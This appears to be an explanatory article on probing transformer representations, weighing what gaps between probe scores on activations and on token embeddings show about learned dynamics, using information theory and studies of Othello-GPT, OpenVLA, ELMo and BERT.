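# What probes reveal about dynamics in transformer activations compared with token embeddings

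## Embeddings, activations and the probes trained on them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many robot controllers. It takes in a sequence of small units, turns each one into a list of numbers (a vector), and revises those vectors layer by layer until the last layer produces a prediction. Because the vectors carry no labels, researchers study what information they hold by training a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a chosen property from them. The property may concern a situation that changes over time, such as the current positions of discs on a game board or how a robot's camera view is about to shift. Such probes often do better on vectors from the middle of a network than on those at its input, and many researchers conclude that the network itself models how the situation changes. Whether that conclusion follows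 depends on what each set of vectors contains and on how researchers train and score the probes.

### From tokens to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector, called the token embedding, in a table learned during training. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small, much-studied model that receives the moves of an Othello game as if they were the words of a sentence. Players can take 60 squares, so the vocabulary has 60 tokens and the table has 60 vectors of 512 numbers each. The move C4 has the same embedding on the third turn as on the thirtieth, although many transformers then add a second vector that marks the position in the sequence.

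The embeddings next pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, made of several attention heads, and a feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that neither layer replaces the vector at a position. Each adds its output to it, and they call the running sum the residual stream. Write $x_t^l$ for the vector at position $t$ after $l$ blocks. In notation close to that of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, one block does this:

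$$m_t^{l} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{Att}_{l,h}\big(x_{1}^{l},\dots,x_{t}^{l}\big), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = m_t^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}_l\big(m_t^{l}\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_{l,h}$ is one attention head and $\mathrm{MLP}_l$ is the feed-forward layer. The formula omits layer normalization, a rescaling step. The starting vector $x_t^0$ is the token embedding, also called layer 0, and the vectors after it are the activations. Each activation equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added since, so information from the embedding persists unless a later layer cancels it.

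Only attention moves information from one position to another. A head at position $t$ computes a weight for each position up to $t$, takes the weighted sum of what it reads at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$. Without attention, a model could predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a "zero-layer" transformer, which can learn little more than which token tends to follow which.

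Nanda and colleagues used a probe to predict which squares were still empty from Othello-GPT's internal representations. Its accuracy was 76.8% on the embedding of the latest move and 98.9% after the first attention layer, before any feed-forward layer. Once a player takes a square, it never becomes empty again, so the list of moves so far determines which squares are empty, and the first attention layer copies that list into the current position.

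Layer numbers need careful reading. The same paper has a column headed $x^0$ that lists 90.9% accuracy for a linear probe classifying squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". A probe this accurate can also distinguish empty from occupied squares at least 90.9% of the time, which the raw embedding does not allow. The figure must therefore come from a later point in the residual stream.

The information in a layer 0 vector also depends on which token positions it comes from. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) gave the language model Pythia-2.8B the names of places and historical figures and read the vector at the last token, the usual choice. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of these names into several tokens, typically three, so the layer 0 vector at that position is the embedding of only the name's last fragment. Other studies use pooling, which averages the vectors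 from many positions into one. A pooled layer 0 vector contains information from every token in the input, but not their order.

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a transformer that takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot" and outputs a robot arm's next movement. Images go through more processing than words before they reach its language model, Llama 2. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the image first goes through two pretrained vision transformers, SigLIP and DINOv2, which together have about 600 million parameters. Each turns the image into 256 patch vectors, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). The model joins the two sets patch by patch, and a small projector network maps them into Llama 2's input space. The resulting vectors are the image "embeddings" at layer 0 of the language model. Because the vision transformers have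 attention layers, each of these vectors can carry information from elsewhere in the image, whereas a word's token embedding cannot carry information from the rest of its sentence.

### Three meanings of "embedding"

The word causes trouble because researchers use it for at least three kinds of input to a probe. (Some use it for the residual stream as well, a habit Elhage and colleagues advise against.)

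The model's own token embeddings are the closest comparison for its activations. They come from the same network, have the same number of dimensions, and were trained to serve the same predictions. But a token embedding encodes only the token and its position in the input sequence.

Static word vectors come from separate methods, such as the widely used GloVe, that never run a transformer. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes the latest English GloVe vectors, which were built by counting how often each pair of words occurs within ten words of each other, then fitting vectors of up to 300 numbers to the table of counts. One version was trained on 11.9 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire, and another on 220 billion tokens of mostly web text. A word's static vector thus summarizes which words appear near it across a whole corpus, but it is the same in every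 sentence. Barenholtz gives the example of "sharp", which has the same vector in "sharp pain" and "sharp suit". To represent a name or a paragraph, researchers average the vectors of its words, which discards word order.

A text embedding is a single vector that a separate trained encoder produces for a whole passage. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared activations with embeddings from one such encoder, gemini-embedding-2, which returns 3,072 numbers. They gave the encoder the story the language model had written up to the point where they recorded the activation. The encoder therefore processed the words in order and in context, with substantial computation, though it was trained for a different purpose than the language model.

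A probe score that beats "the embedding" can mean different things, depending on the type of embedding. Comparing activations with token embeddings shows what changed between a network's input and its middle. Comparing them with static vectors shows how far word associations go without any processing of the sentence. Comparing them with a text embedding tests whether they offer something that another capable network does not extract from the same text.

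### Training and testing a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the probe its name. They fitted a small classifier to every layer of an image-recognition network and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, which classifies photographs, a probe on the input pixels was wrong 99% of the time and a probe on the last block 31%, with the error falling at almost every step between. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice back to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors.

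Alain and Bengio's probes kept improving from layer to layer, even though no layer can hold more information about the input than the input itself. They attributed this to the layers putting the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Later work on "usable information" made this idea precise.

The procedure for training a probe has changed little. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs and saves the vector at a chosen layer and position. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. The researcher labels each vector with the property the probe should predict, then splits the labeled vectors into training, validation and test sets. The researcher fits the probe's weights on the training set, chooses settings such as the strength of regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small) on the validation set, and reports the score on the test set, which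 played no role in either step.

The way data are split into training and test sets matters a good deal when the data unfold over time, because neighboring moments resemble each other. If moves from one game fall in both sets, a probe can score well by recognizing a game from its training data. Jung and colleagues used 300 stories for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, and never divided a story between sets. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 separate games. Li and colleagues instead split individual pairs of activation and label at random, 80% to 20%, which does not by itself keep each game in one set.

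Most probes are linear. To choose among classes, a linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$: one weighted sum of the entries of the vector $x$ per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. To predict a number, it uses linear regression, usually with a penalty on the weights. A multilayer probe adds a nonlinear step, as in $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Multilayer probes can find information that no weighted sum reveals. On Othello-GPT's activations, Li and colleagues' linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while their two-layer probes got as few as 1.7% wrong.

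A complex probe's accuracy is harder to interpret than a linear probe's. Belinkov reports the common view that a linear probe is more likely to pick up features the network itself uses, whereas a complex probe may compute the property on its own or memorize its training examples. Control tasks help detect this memorization. The choice of labels also matters. When Nanda and colleagues relabeled Othello discs from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", a linear probe classified more than 99% of squares correctly.

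### Reading the scores

Studies of dynamics report mainly four metrics. The table defines each one, in line with scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* documentation, and gives the score that a predictor with no information from the vector would get.

| Metric | What it measures | Score without information |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of predictions that are correct | Share of the most common class |
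| R squared | $1-\sum(y-\hat y)^2/\sum(y-\bar y)^2$: how far the squared error falls below that of always guessing the average | 0, and lower on new data if the probe fits noise |
| AUC | Chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one | 0.5 |
| Average precision | $\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})P_n$: precision $P$ (share of flagged examples that are truly positive), averaged as recall $R$ (share of positives found) rises | Share of positives in the data |

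Readers are most likely to go wrong with the last column. In Nanda and colleagues' results, a linear probe for black, white and empty scores 62.2% in the $x^0$ column, but guessing the most frequent state of each square at each turn, without looking at any vector, scores 61.8%. For average precision, the chance level depends on how common the label is. In the stories of Jung and colleagues, about 26% of events change a relationship between characters and 58% change the outer world of the story, so an average precision of 0.58 would be a strong result for relationships but no better than chance for the outer world.

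AUC and average precision can also give very different impressions of the same probe. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) simulates a classifier for a rare class that reaches an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disproves the claim, made in many textbooks and papers, that average precision is the better measure whenever positives are rare. AUC counts every ranking mistake equally, while average precision counts mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily, so the better choice depends on the use.

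The accuracy gap is the probe's score on activations minus its score on the baseline, in whichever metric the study uses. A gap of 0.1 in R squared therefore can't be compared directly with a gap of 0.1 in AUC.

### What the probes predict

Dynamics means how a state changes over time, and researchers have turned it into three sorts of label.

A probe can be trained to predict the current state of a changing world. In Othello, for example, it might predict whether each square is black, white or empty after twenty moves. The transformer's input contains only the moves, and a disc placed on the third move may have changed color several times since, because a player flips any line of opposing discs caught between two of their own. Working out the colors in general therefore requires applying the rules move by move, or an equivalent computation.

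A probe can also be trained to predict the change to a later state. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) average the patch embeddings of a camera frame into one vector $e_t$ and train the probe to predict the state transition vector, $e_{t+K}-e_t$, for $K$ of 1, 3, 10 or 30 time steps. They subtract the present frame's embedding because consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a probe could score very well on the next frame by repeating the present one, without capturing how the scene moves.

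A probe can also be trained to predict what the model will output later. Jung and colleagues had language models write long stories and, at the end of each event, used a probe to predict whether the next event would change something within a character, between characters or in the story's world (one event can do several of these). Another language model labeled the events after reading the finished story. The probe makes its prediction before the next event is written, and the text so far does not fully determine that event because the writing model picks its words partly at random.

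### From a gap to a claim about the model

Molinari and colleagues set out the usual reasoning unusually plainly. They grant that a good score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network computes, and they train probes on the embeddings to rule that out. From the higher scores on activations they conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, meaning an internal representation of how its environment changes. Step by step, the inference runs:

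1. On held-out data, probes trained on a transformer's activations predict the dynamics better than probes trained on its embeddings of the same inputs.
2. The probes on both sides are of the same kind, and they learn from the same labels in the same way.
3. The extra predictive power therefore comes from the computation that the transformer performs between its embeddings and its activations, and not from the probe.
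4. The transformer therefore represents the dynamics.

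## What theory says a gap can mean

The third step of this argument is that the gap comes from the transformer's own computation. A basic result of information theory seems to rule this out. A transformer computes its activations only from its input and its fixed weights, so any information in an activation about a game board or a kitchen counter must already have been in the input.

Claude Shannon's measure of information makes this exact. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about a property $Y$, in bits, and the mutual information $I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$ is the part of that uncertainty that knowing $X$ removes. The data-processing inequality states that applying a function $f$ to $X$ never adds any:

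$$I(f(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

The inequality also covers labels about the future. When a language model is partway through a story, its activation is a function of the text so far, so it can't contain more information about the next event than that text does. The weights store what the model learned in training, such as the rules of Othello, but this doesn't change the result. Shannon's measure assumes an observer who already knows exactly how inputs and labels are related and can calculate without limit, so the weights add nothing to what that observer knows.

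### The same information at every layer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew a bleak conclusion from this. They worked with BERT, an early transformer language model, and treated probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between its vectors and a property $T$, such as a word's part of speech. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vectors for two different sentences. Some function then turns the vectors back into the sentence $S$, and the inequality applies twice:

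$$I(T;S)\ \ge\ I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))\ \ge\ I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big)=I(T;S)$$

BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain sentence does, so a perfect probe would measure a property of language rather than of BERT.

In 2020 the uniqueness of the vectors was only an assumption, though a mild one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved it in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) for decoder-only language models, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. The squared distance between the last-token vectors of two different prompts is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so small that random initialization has probability zero of landing in it. At least one setting of the weights separates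 the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere, and gradient descent does not move the weights into the small set. The researchers also compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion in total, and found no two prompts with the same vector at any layer they checked. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small at every position.

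The result has limits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in full precision or at 8 bits, but a modest number when activations are rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem, so for a robot controller such as OpenVLA, the theory guarantees that activations contain no more information than the input, but not that they retain all of it.

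For text models, a probe on the full prompt and a probe on the activations have the same information available, but a probe may not be able to use all of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts Nikolaou and colleagues found had activations 0.001 apart at the first layer. A distance that small is enough for a proof, but it may be of little use to a probe that has to learn from a few thousand examples.

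### Information that a probe can use

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) accepts the mathematics but rejects the premise that probing should estimate mutual information. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted version does, because unlimited computation could break the code. The decrypted version is still more useful to someone who wants to know the topic, because the decoding is already done. Similarly, assigning each sentence a unique whole number preserves all the information in the sentence but does not analyze its grammar. On this view, a probe measures how much the network has done to make information easier to use.

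The measure they used comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It begins with a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. Each member $f$ takes a vector $x$ and returns probabilities for the possible labels; $f[x](y)$ is the probability it gives to label $y$. The V-entropy is the average surprise of the best member:

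$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E_{x,y}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

V-information, or usable information, is the amount by which the vector reduces that surprise:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor gets no vector and must give the same probabilities every time. V-information is never negative, because the family must include predictors that ignore their input. A linear probe can do this by setting its weights to zero. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For smaller families the data-processing inequality fails, and a function that decrypts a message or rearranges a vector can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this is not a contradiction, because the function only makes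 existing information more usable.

Ordinary probe training approximates these quantities. Training searches $\mathcal V$ for the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy, which is the average surprise in the formula, and the test set estimates how well that predictor does in general. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear regression with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information equals R squared times the total variance of the target. If two probes predict the same camera-frame changes, the gap in R squared between them is therefore proportional to the gap in usable information. A gap in accuracy is a less reliable measure, because a probe can assign higher probability to its correct answers without getting more of them right.

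### Two sources of a gap

Usable information explains how activations can beat the input they came from. It doesn't yet say what a given gap consists of. Write $S$ for the full input, $B$ for the baseline vector and $A$ for the activation. Adding and subtracting the same terms splits the gap into parts:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y)-I_{\mathcal V}(B\to Y)=\underbrace{I(S;Y)-I(B;Y)}_{\text{missing input}}+\underbrace{I(B;Y)-I_{\mathcal V}(B\to Y)}_{\text{unreadable form}}-\underbrace{\big[I(S;Y)-I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y)\big]}_{\text{not readable from }A}$$

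The missing-input term is large when the baseline probe received less information than the transformer did, for example one token out of thirty, or an average that discards word order. The unreadable-form term is large when the baseline contains the necessary information but no probe in the family can extract it. The last term subtracts the information that the probe fails to extract from the activation.

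Only the unreadable-form term compares representations of the same input. The missing-input term depends on the data and the researcher's choice of baseline, not on the network's weights. Pimentel and colleagues isolate this term, which they call the gain, and interpret it as what the rest of a sentence reveals about a word's label beyond the word itself. A transformer has to move that context to the position where the probe reads it, but moving context doesn't always require trained weights. In ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers, random weights above the embedding layer raised a probe's accuracy at classifying the relation between two phrases from 55.8% to 69.1%. With the trained weights, it reached 75.2%.

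### A label that no single word reveals

Sentiment with negation shows how a gap can come from form alone. "Wonderful" is positive and "terrible" is negative. Adding "not" makes the first negative and, for this example, the second positive. Let $p$ be 1 for a positive adjective and 0 for a negative one, and let $n$ be 1 if the phrase contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of $p$ and $n$, so the phrase is positive when exactly one of them is 1.

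Suppose the baseline is the sum of the token embeddings. A linear probe on a sum of vectors gives each token a fixed number of points and adds them up. With $a$ for the probe's constant and the rest of the phrase, $b$ for the difference between a positive and a negative adjective, and $c$ for "not", the scores are:

| Phrase | $p$ | $n$ | Label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0 | 0 | negative | $a$ |
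| wonderful | 1 | 0 | positive | $a+b$ |
| not terrible | 0 | 1 | positive | $a+c$ |
| not wonderful | 1 | 1 | negative | $a+b+c$ |

The probe must score the positive phrases above zero and the negative ones below zero. But the two positive scores add up to $2a+b+c$, and so do the two negative scores. The same sum would have to be both above and below zero, which is impossible.

A linear rule can still get three of the four phrases right, for instance by calling everything positive except "terrible". A commenter makes this point in the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong: computing OR instead of XOR yields about 75%. Standard training does not lead there, however, because it minimizes cross-entropy and not the number of errors. Let the margin $m$ be the score for a positive phrase and minus the score for a negative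 one. The cross-entropy for one phrase is $\ell(m)=\log_2(1+e^{-m})$, a convex function, so its average over the four phrases is at least its value at the average margin:

$$\tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\ell(m_i)\ \ge\ \ell\!\left(\frac{(a+b)+(a+c)-a-(a+b+c)}{4}\right)=\ell(0)=1\text{ bit}$$

Random guessing would also score one bit, so the linear V-information is exactly zero, even though the sum of the embeddings completely determines the label. The same holds for any number of adjectives, as long as positive and negative ones are equally common and each appears equally often with and without "not". Averaging the embeddings instead of summing them gives the same result if all the phrases have the same number of tokens.

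A multilayer probe can escape this. If it can recover $p$ and $n$ from the summed vector with weighted sums, one ReLU unit is enough:

$$p+n-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p+n-1)$$

The expression equals 1 when exactly one of $p$ and $n$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. A researcher who used such a probe on both the activations and the embeddings might find no gap, even with the same network and data. If the baseline were the adjective's embedding alone, no probe, however large, could beat chance, because the baseline would leave out "not". The source of a gap therefore depends on the baseline and the probe as well as the label.

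Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, ran this test on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google with 26 layers. Leung averaged each layer's vectors over the prompt, trained linear probes on 192 prompts and tested them on 64 others. Accuracy was 0.500 at layer 0 and between 0.56 and 0.64 at layers 1 to 3. It then climbed from 0.73 at layer 4 to 1.000 at layer 8 and stayed there. With 64 test prompts, chance can move a score by about six points either way, so the rise is clear only from layer 4. For plain sentiment without negation, a probe on the same model scored 1.000 at layer 0, even though none of the test adjectives appeared in training. Positive adjectives have similar embeddings, so the probe could classify them without any computation by the transformer layers.

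So some computation in Gemma's first eight layers makes the combined label linearly readable. Leung claims only that the probe shows the depth at which the label becomes readable, not which attention heads or feed-forward layers compute it. According to the LessWrong discussion, language models also make XORs of unrelated features readable, and one commenter suggests that this happens by accident. A network may compute feature A slightly differently when feature B is present, and if the difference is systematic, a linear probe can recover A XOR B even though the network has no use for it. In Leung's prompts, the XOR is what the phrase means, so the model plausibly needs it, but the probe's score doesn't show whether it does.

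### A board that the last move cannot reveal

Board games show the opposite case, in which the token embedding lacks the information the probe needs. Suppose a probe must predict the contents of every square on an Othello board after twenty moves, and the baseline probe gets only the token embedding of the twentieth move. That embedding is one of 60 vectors, so the baseline probe can give at most 60 different answers, no matter how large it is or how many games it is trained on. Its answer therefore carries at most $\log_2 60\approx5.9$ bits about the board, while the colors of the 24 discs on the board can take up to 24 bits to specify.

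The gap between this baseline and an activation is bound to be large, much of it only because the transformer had nineteen more moves to work with. Two fairer baselines, also called "the embeddings", use all twenty moves. The first adds up their embeddings. As long as the 60 possible moves have linearly independent embeddings, which 512 dimensions easily allow, a linear probe can tell from the sum which squares players have taken, but not in what order, and the colors depend on the order. The second baseline keeps the order by placing the twenty embeddings side by side in one long vector. This vector contains all the information needed to work out the board, so if a linear probe still does worse on it than on a single activation, the network must have put the board into a more readable form.

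### Subtracting scores or adding the baseline

Most studies train one probe on the activation and another on the baseline, then subtract. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing:

$$\mathrm{Perf}(A)-\mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

In conditional probing, which they proposed instead, both probes receive the baseline. One also gets the activation, and the other gets a vector of zeros in its place:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;A])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

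If performance is negative cross-entropy, the subtraction estimates $I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y)-I_{\mathcal V}(B\to Y)$, and conditional probing estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,A)$$

A probe comparison can subtract the baseline's score from the activation's, or measure what the activation adds to the baseline. With a perfect probe, the two methods would agree whenever the baseline is a function of the activation, since the activation would then contain everything in the baseline. With a limited probe, they can differ widely. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes part of speech only for words that are ambiguous on their own, such as "love". Few words are like this, so the representation scores below a plain word embedding, and subtraction gives a negative result even though the representation captures exactly what context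 adds.

The same thing can happen with motion. Suppose a probe must predict where an object will be in one second. Its current position has a variance of 9 across scenes, and its movement during that second has a variance of 1, independent of position. If the embedding reveals only the position and the activation reveals only the movement, the embedding gets an R squared of 0.9 and the activation gets 0.1. Subtracting the embedding's score from the activation's gives −0.8. Conditional probing instead subtracts the embedding's score from the score for both together, which gives 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, the full share of the variance due to movement. Molinari and colleagues avoid part of this problem by predicting the change between frames.

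Subtraction can err only by underestimating the conditional score. The conditional score minus the subtracted score equals $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A,B)$, which is what the baseline adds to the activation and can't be negative. With enough data, a positive gap found by subtraction therefore remains positive under conditional probing. Null results, negative results, and curves that fall in later layers are worth rechecking with conditional probing.

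Hewitt and colleagues found such a curve. They probed ELMo, with its embedding layer as the baseline, and scored five properties in bits:

| Property | Layer 1, subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, subtracted | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (finer, English-specific tags) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
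| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Measured by subtraction, the second layer has a fifth less part-of-speech information than the first. Conditional probing cuts the loss from 0.04 bits to 0.02 for the 17 broad tags and to 0.01 for the finer ones. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, the subtracted score for parts of speech declines in the later layers, while the conditional score stays high much deeper into the network. The later layers lose the part of this information that the embeddings already supplied. For named entities and sentiment, both methods give the same pattern. In theory, a conditional score cannot be lower than the subtracted one, but one entry in the table is, for sentiment at layer 1, so differences of 0.01 bits are within the error of the estimates.

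Conditional probing does not correct for input that the baseline lacks. If the baseline contains only the last of twenty moves in an Othello game, the activation still gets full credit for information from the other nineteen.

### Counting the effort

V-information depends on the best predictor in the family and doesn't measure how hard that predictor is to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that includes this difficulty. In its setup, Alice has a set of vectors with their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors predict the labels well, she can send a trained probe and a short list of corrections. The message's total length is the description length, which includes the bits for both the probe and the corrections.

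They computed it in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe directly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution $\pi$ over the probe's weights, training produces another distribution $q$, and the cost of the probe is the distance between them:

$$L^{\mathrm{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without compression, at $\log_2K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the labels run out:

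$$L^{\mathrm{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

When a probe learns quickly from a representation, the online code gives a short message because the probe compresses the labels well from early on. The code needs only an ordinary probe, which Voita and Titov retrained on growing portions of the data, from 0.1% to 100%.

Description length can show a difference that is hard to see in accuracy. From ELMo's embedding layer to its first contextual layer, part-of-speech accuracy rose from 93.7% to 97.5%, while description length, measured with a variational code, fell from 163 to 85 kilobits. On a control task that assigned each word a random tag, the embedding layer reached a higher accuracy than on real tags, 96.3%, but required 267 kilobits. Across ten probes of different sizes and depths, accuracy at the embedding layer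 was lower on the real task than on the control in eight cases, but the real task never had the longer description length.

Counting the bits that describe the probe separately from the bits that correct its predictions also helps distinguish missing input from input in a form that is hard to read. The predictions can't save more bits than the mutual information between vector and label, so a baseline that lacks input needs many bits of corrections however good the probe is. Voita and Titov explain the large number of correction bits at ELMo's embedding layer this way. A baseline that has the input in an awkward form, like the summed embeddings in the XOR example, would instead need a probe that takes more bits to describe.

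Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, reached a similar position and revised the pessimistic conclusion of the year before. They measure the information that a learner can extract after seeing $N$ labeled examples. The data-processing inequality does not hold for this quantity, so processing can increase it. As $N$ grows, it approaches V-information, or Shannon's mutual information if the learner's family of predictors includes the true one. With very few examples, the learner overfitted to BERT's long vectors and predicted worse than if it had ignored them. Overfitting alone can therefore make activations score below a baseline with shorter vectors.

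### How strong a probe should be

All of these measures except Shannon's depend on the choice of probe, and researchers disagree about how to make it.

Pimentel and colleagues made the case for the strongest probe available. The cross-entropy $H_q(T\mid R)$ of any probe $q$ on a representation $R$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

A probe gives a lower bound on the information in a representation, and a better probe tightens that bound, so a weak probe can only underestimate the information. A gap is the difference between two such bounds, so it can be too large or too small. Some researchers see no distinction between a probe that finds structure and one that learns the task, since a probe can learn the task only from what the vectors contain. In one case they discuss, a linear probe found parts of speech more easily in ELMo's second layer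 than in its word embeddings, but a probe with one hidden layer found no such advantage. They take the linear result to show at most that the second layer makes the information more accessible.

The paper's experiments compared BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, using deep probes, the best of 50 trained for each estimate. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. On grammatical relations it did better in all eleven, by at most 12%. Several of the estimated part-of-speech gains were negative, although the true gain cannot be. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of fitting probes with limited data, so even the strongest available probe fell short of the ideal one that its argument requires.

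The encrypted document shows why simple probes are useful. A probe that can break the code scores equally well on the encrypted and decrypted versions, so its score doesn't show whether the probe or the network did the decrypting. A linear probe can compute very little, so if it scores well, the network must have done most of the computation. Linear readability also matters for the network's own computation, because attention heads and feed-forward layers begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. Simple probes have practical advantages too. Alain and Bengio note that fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum, and the error bounds of Xu and colleagues are tighter for simpler families of probes.

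A linear probe can miss information that a network uses. In a typical classifier, only the final layer feeds directly into a linear readout, while earlier layers feed into nonlinear computation. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish features that a network stores linearly, by adding a direction for each, from features that a linear probe can recover. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ neurons are enough to store them all when the decoder may be nonlinear. That guarantee does not cover linear probes, so a low score from one is weak evidence that a property is absent.

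Several proposals lie in between. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity instead of a single score. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which stronger probes raised all the scores but didn't change the ranking of representations. The dispute matters less in such cases. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that receives the vectors. They built a probe shaped like an attention head. It extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the grammatical tree of an English sentence from BERT's seventh layer, while a more restricted probe of the kind used in earlier work extracted 23. BERT's attention heads could therefore use the grammar, but none of them produced weights that closely resembled those trees, so it remained unclear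 whether they do.

If the embedding baseline contains the full input, a strong enough probe with enough training data must eventually close the gap between activations and embeddings, because by the data-processing inequality the activations can't contain more information about the label than the input does. If the baseline lacks input that bears on the label, no probe can close the gap completely. Testing probes of different strengths on both activations and embeddings can help distinguish these cases, but a gap that closes is easier to interpret than one that remains. A gap may remain only because the probe had too little training data. For example, to work out an Othello board from a list of moves, a probe would have to learn the rules from labeled positions, and a researcher may run out of positions long before it succeeds.

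## Controls for the probe, the network and the selection of results

A probe can do better on activations than on embeddings for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. It may have memorized its training examples or be detecting only how far along a game or story is. A transformer's architecture can make a label easier to read even when its weights are random. The activation vectors may be longer than the embeddings, their probe may be better tuned, or their test set may be leaky. A researcher who tries sixteen layers and reports the best one will also usually find a gap even where none exists. Each of these explanations has its own control, which doesn't rule out the others.

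### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorizing. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. ELMo, the network they probed, could not have learned these tags because the researchers invented them after its training, so a probe can score well only by recognizing each word and recalling its tag from the probe's training set. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

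| Vectors | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
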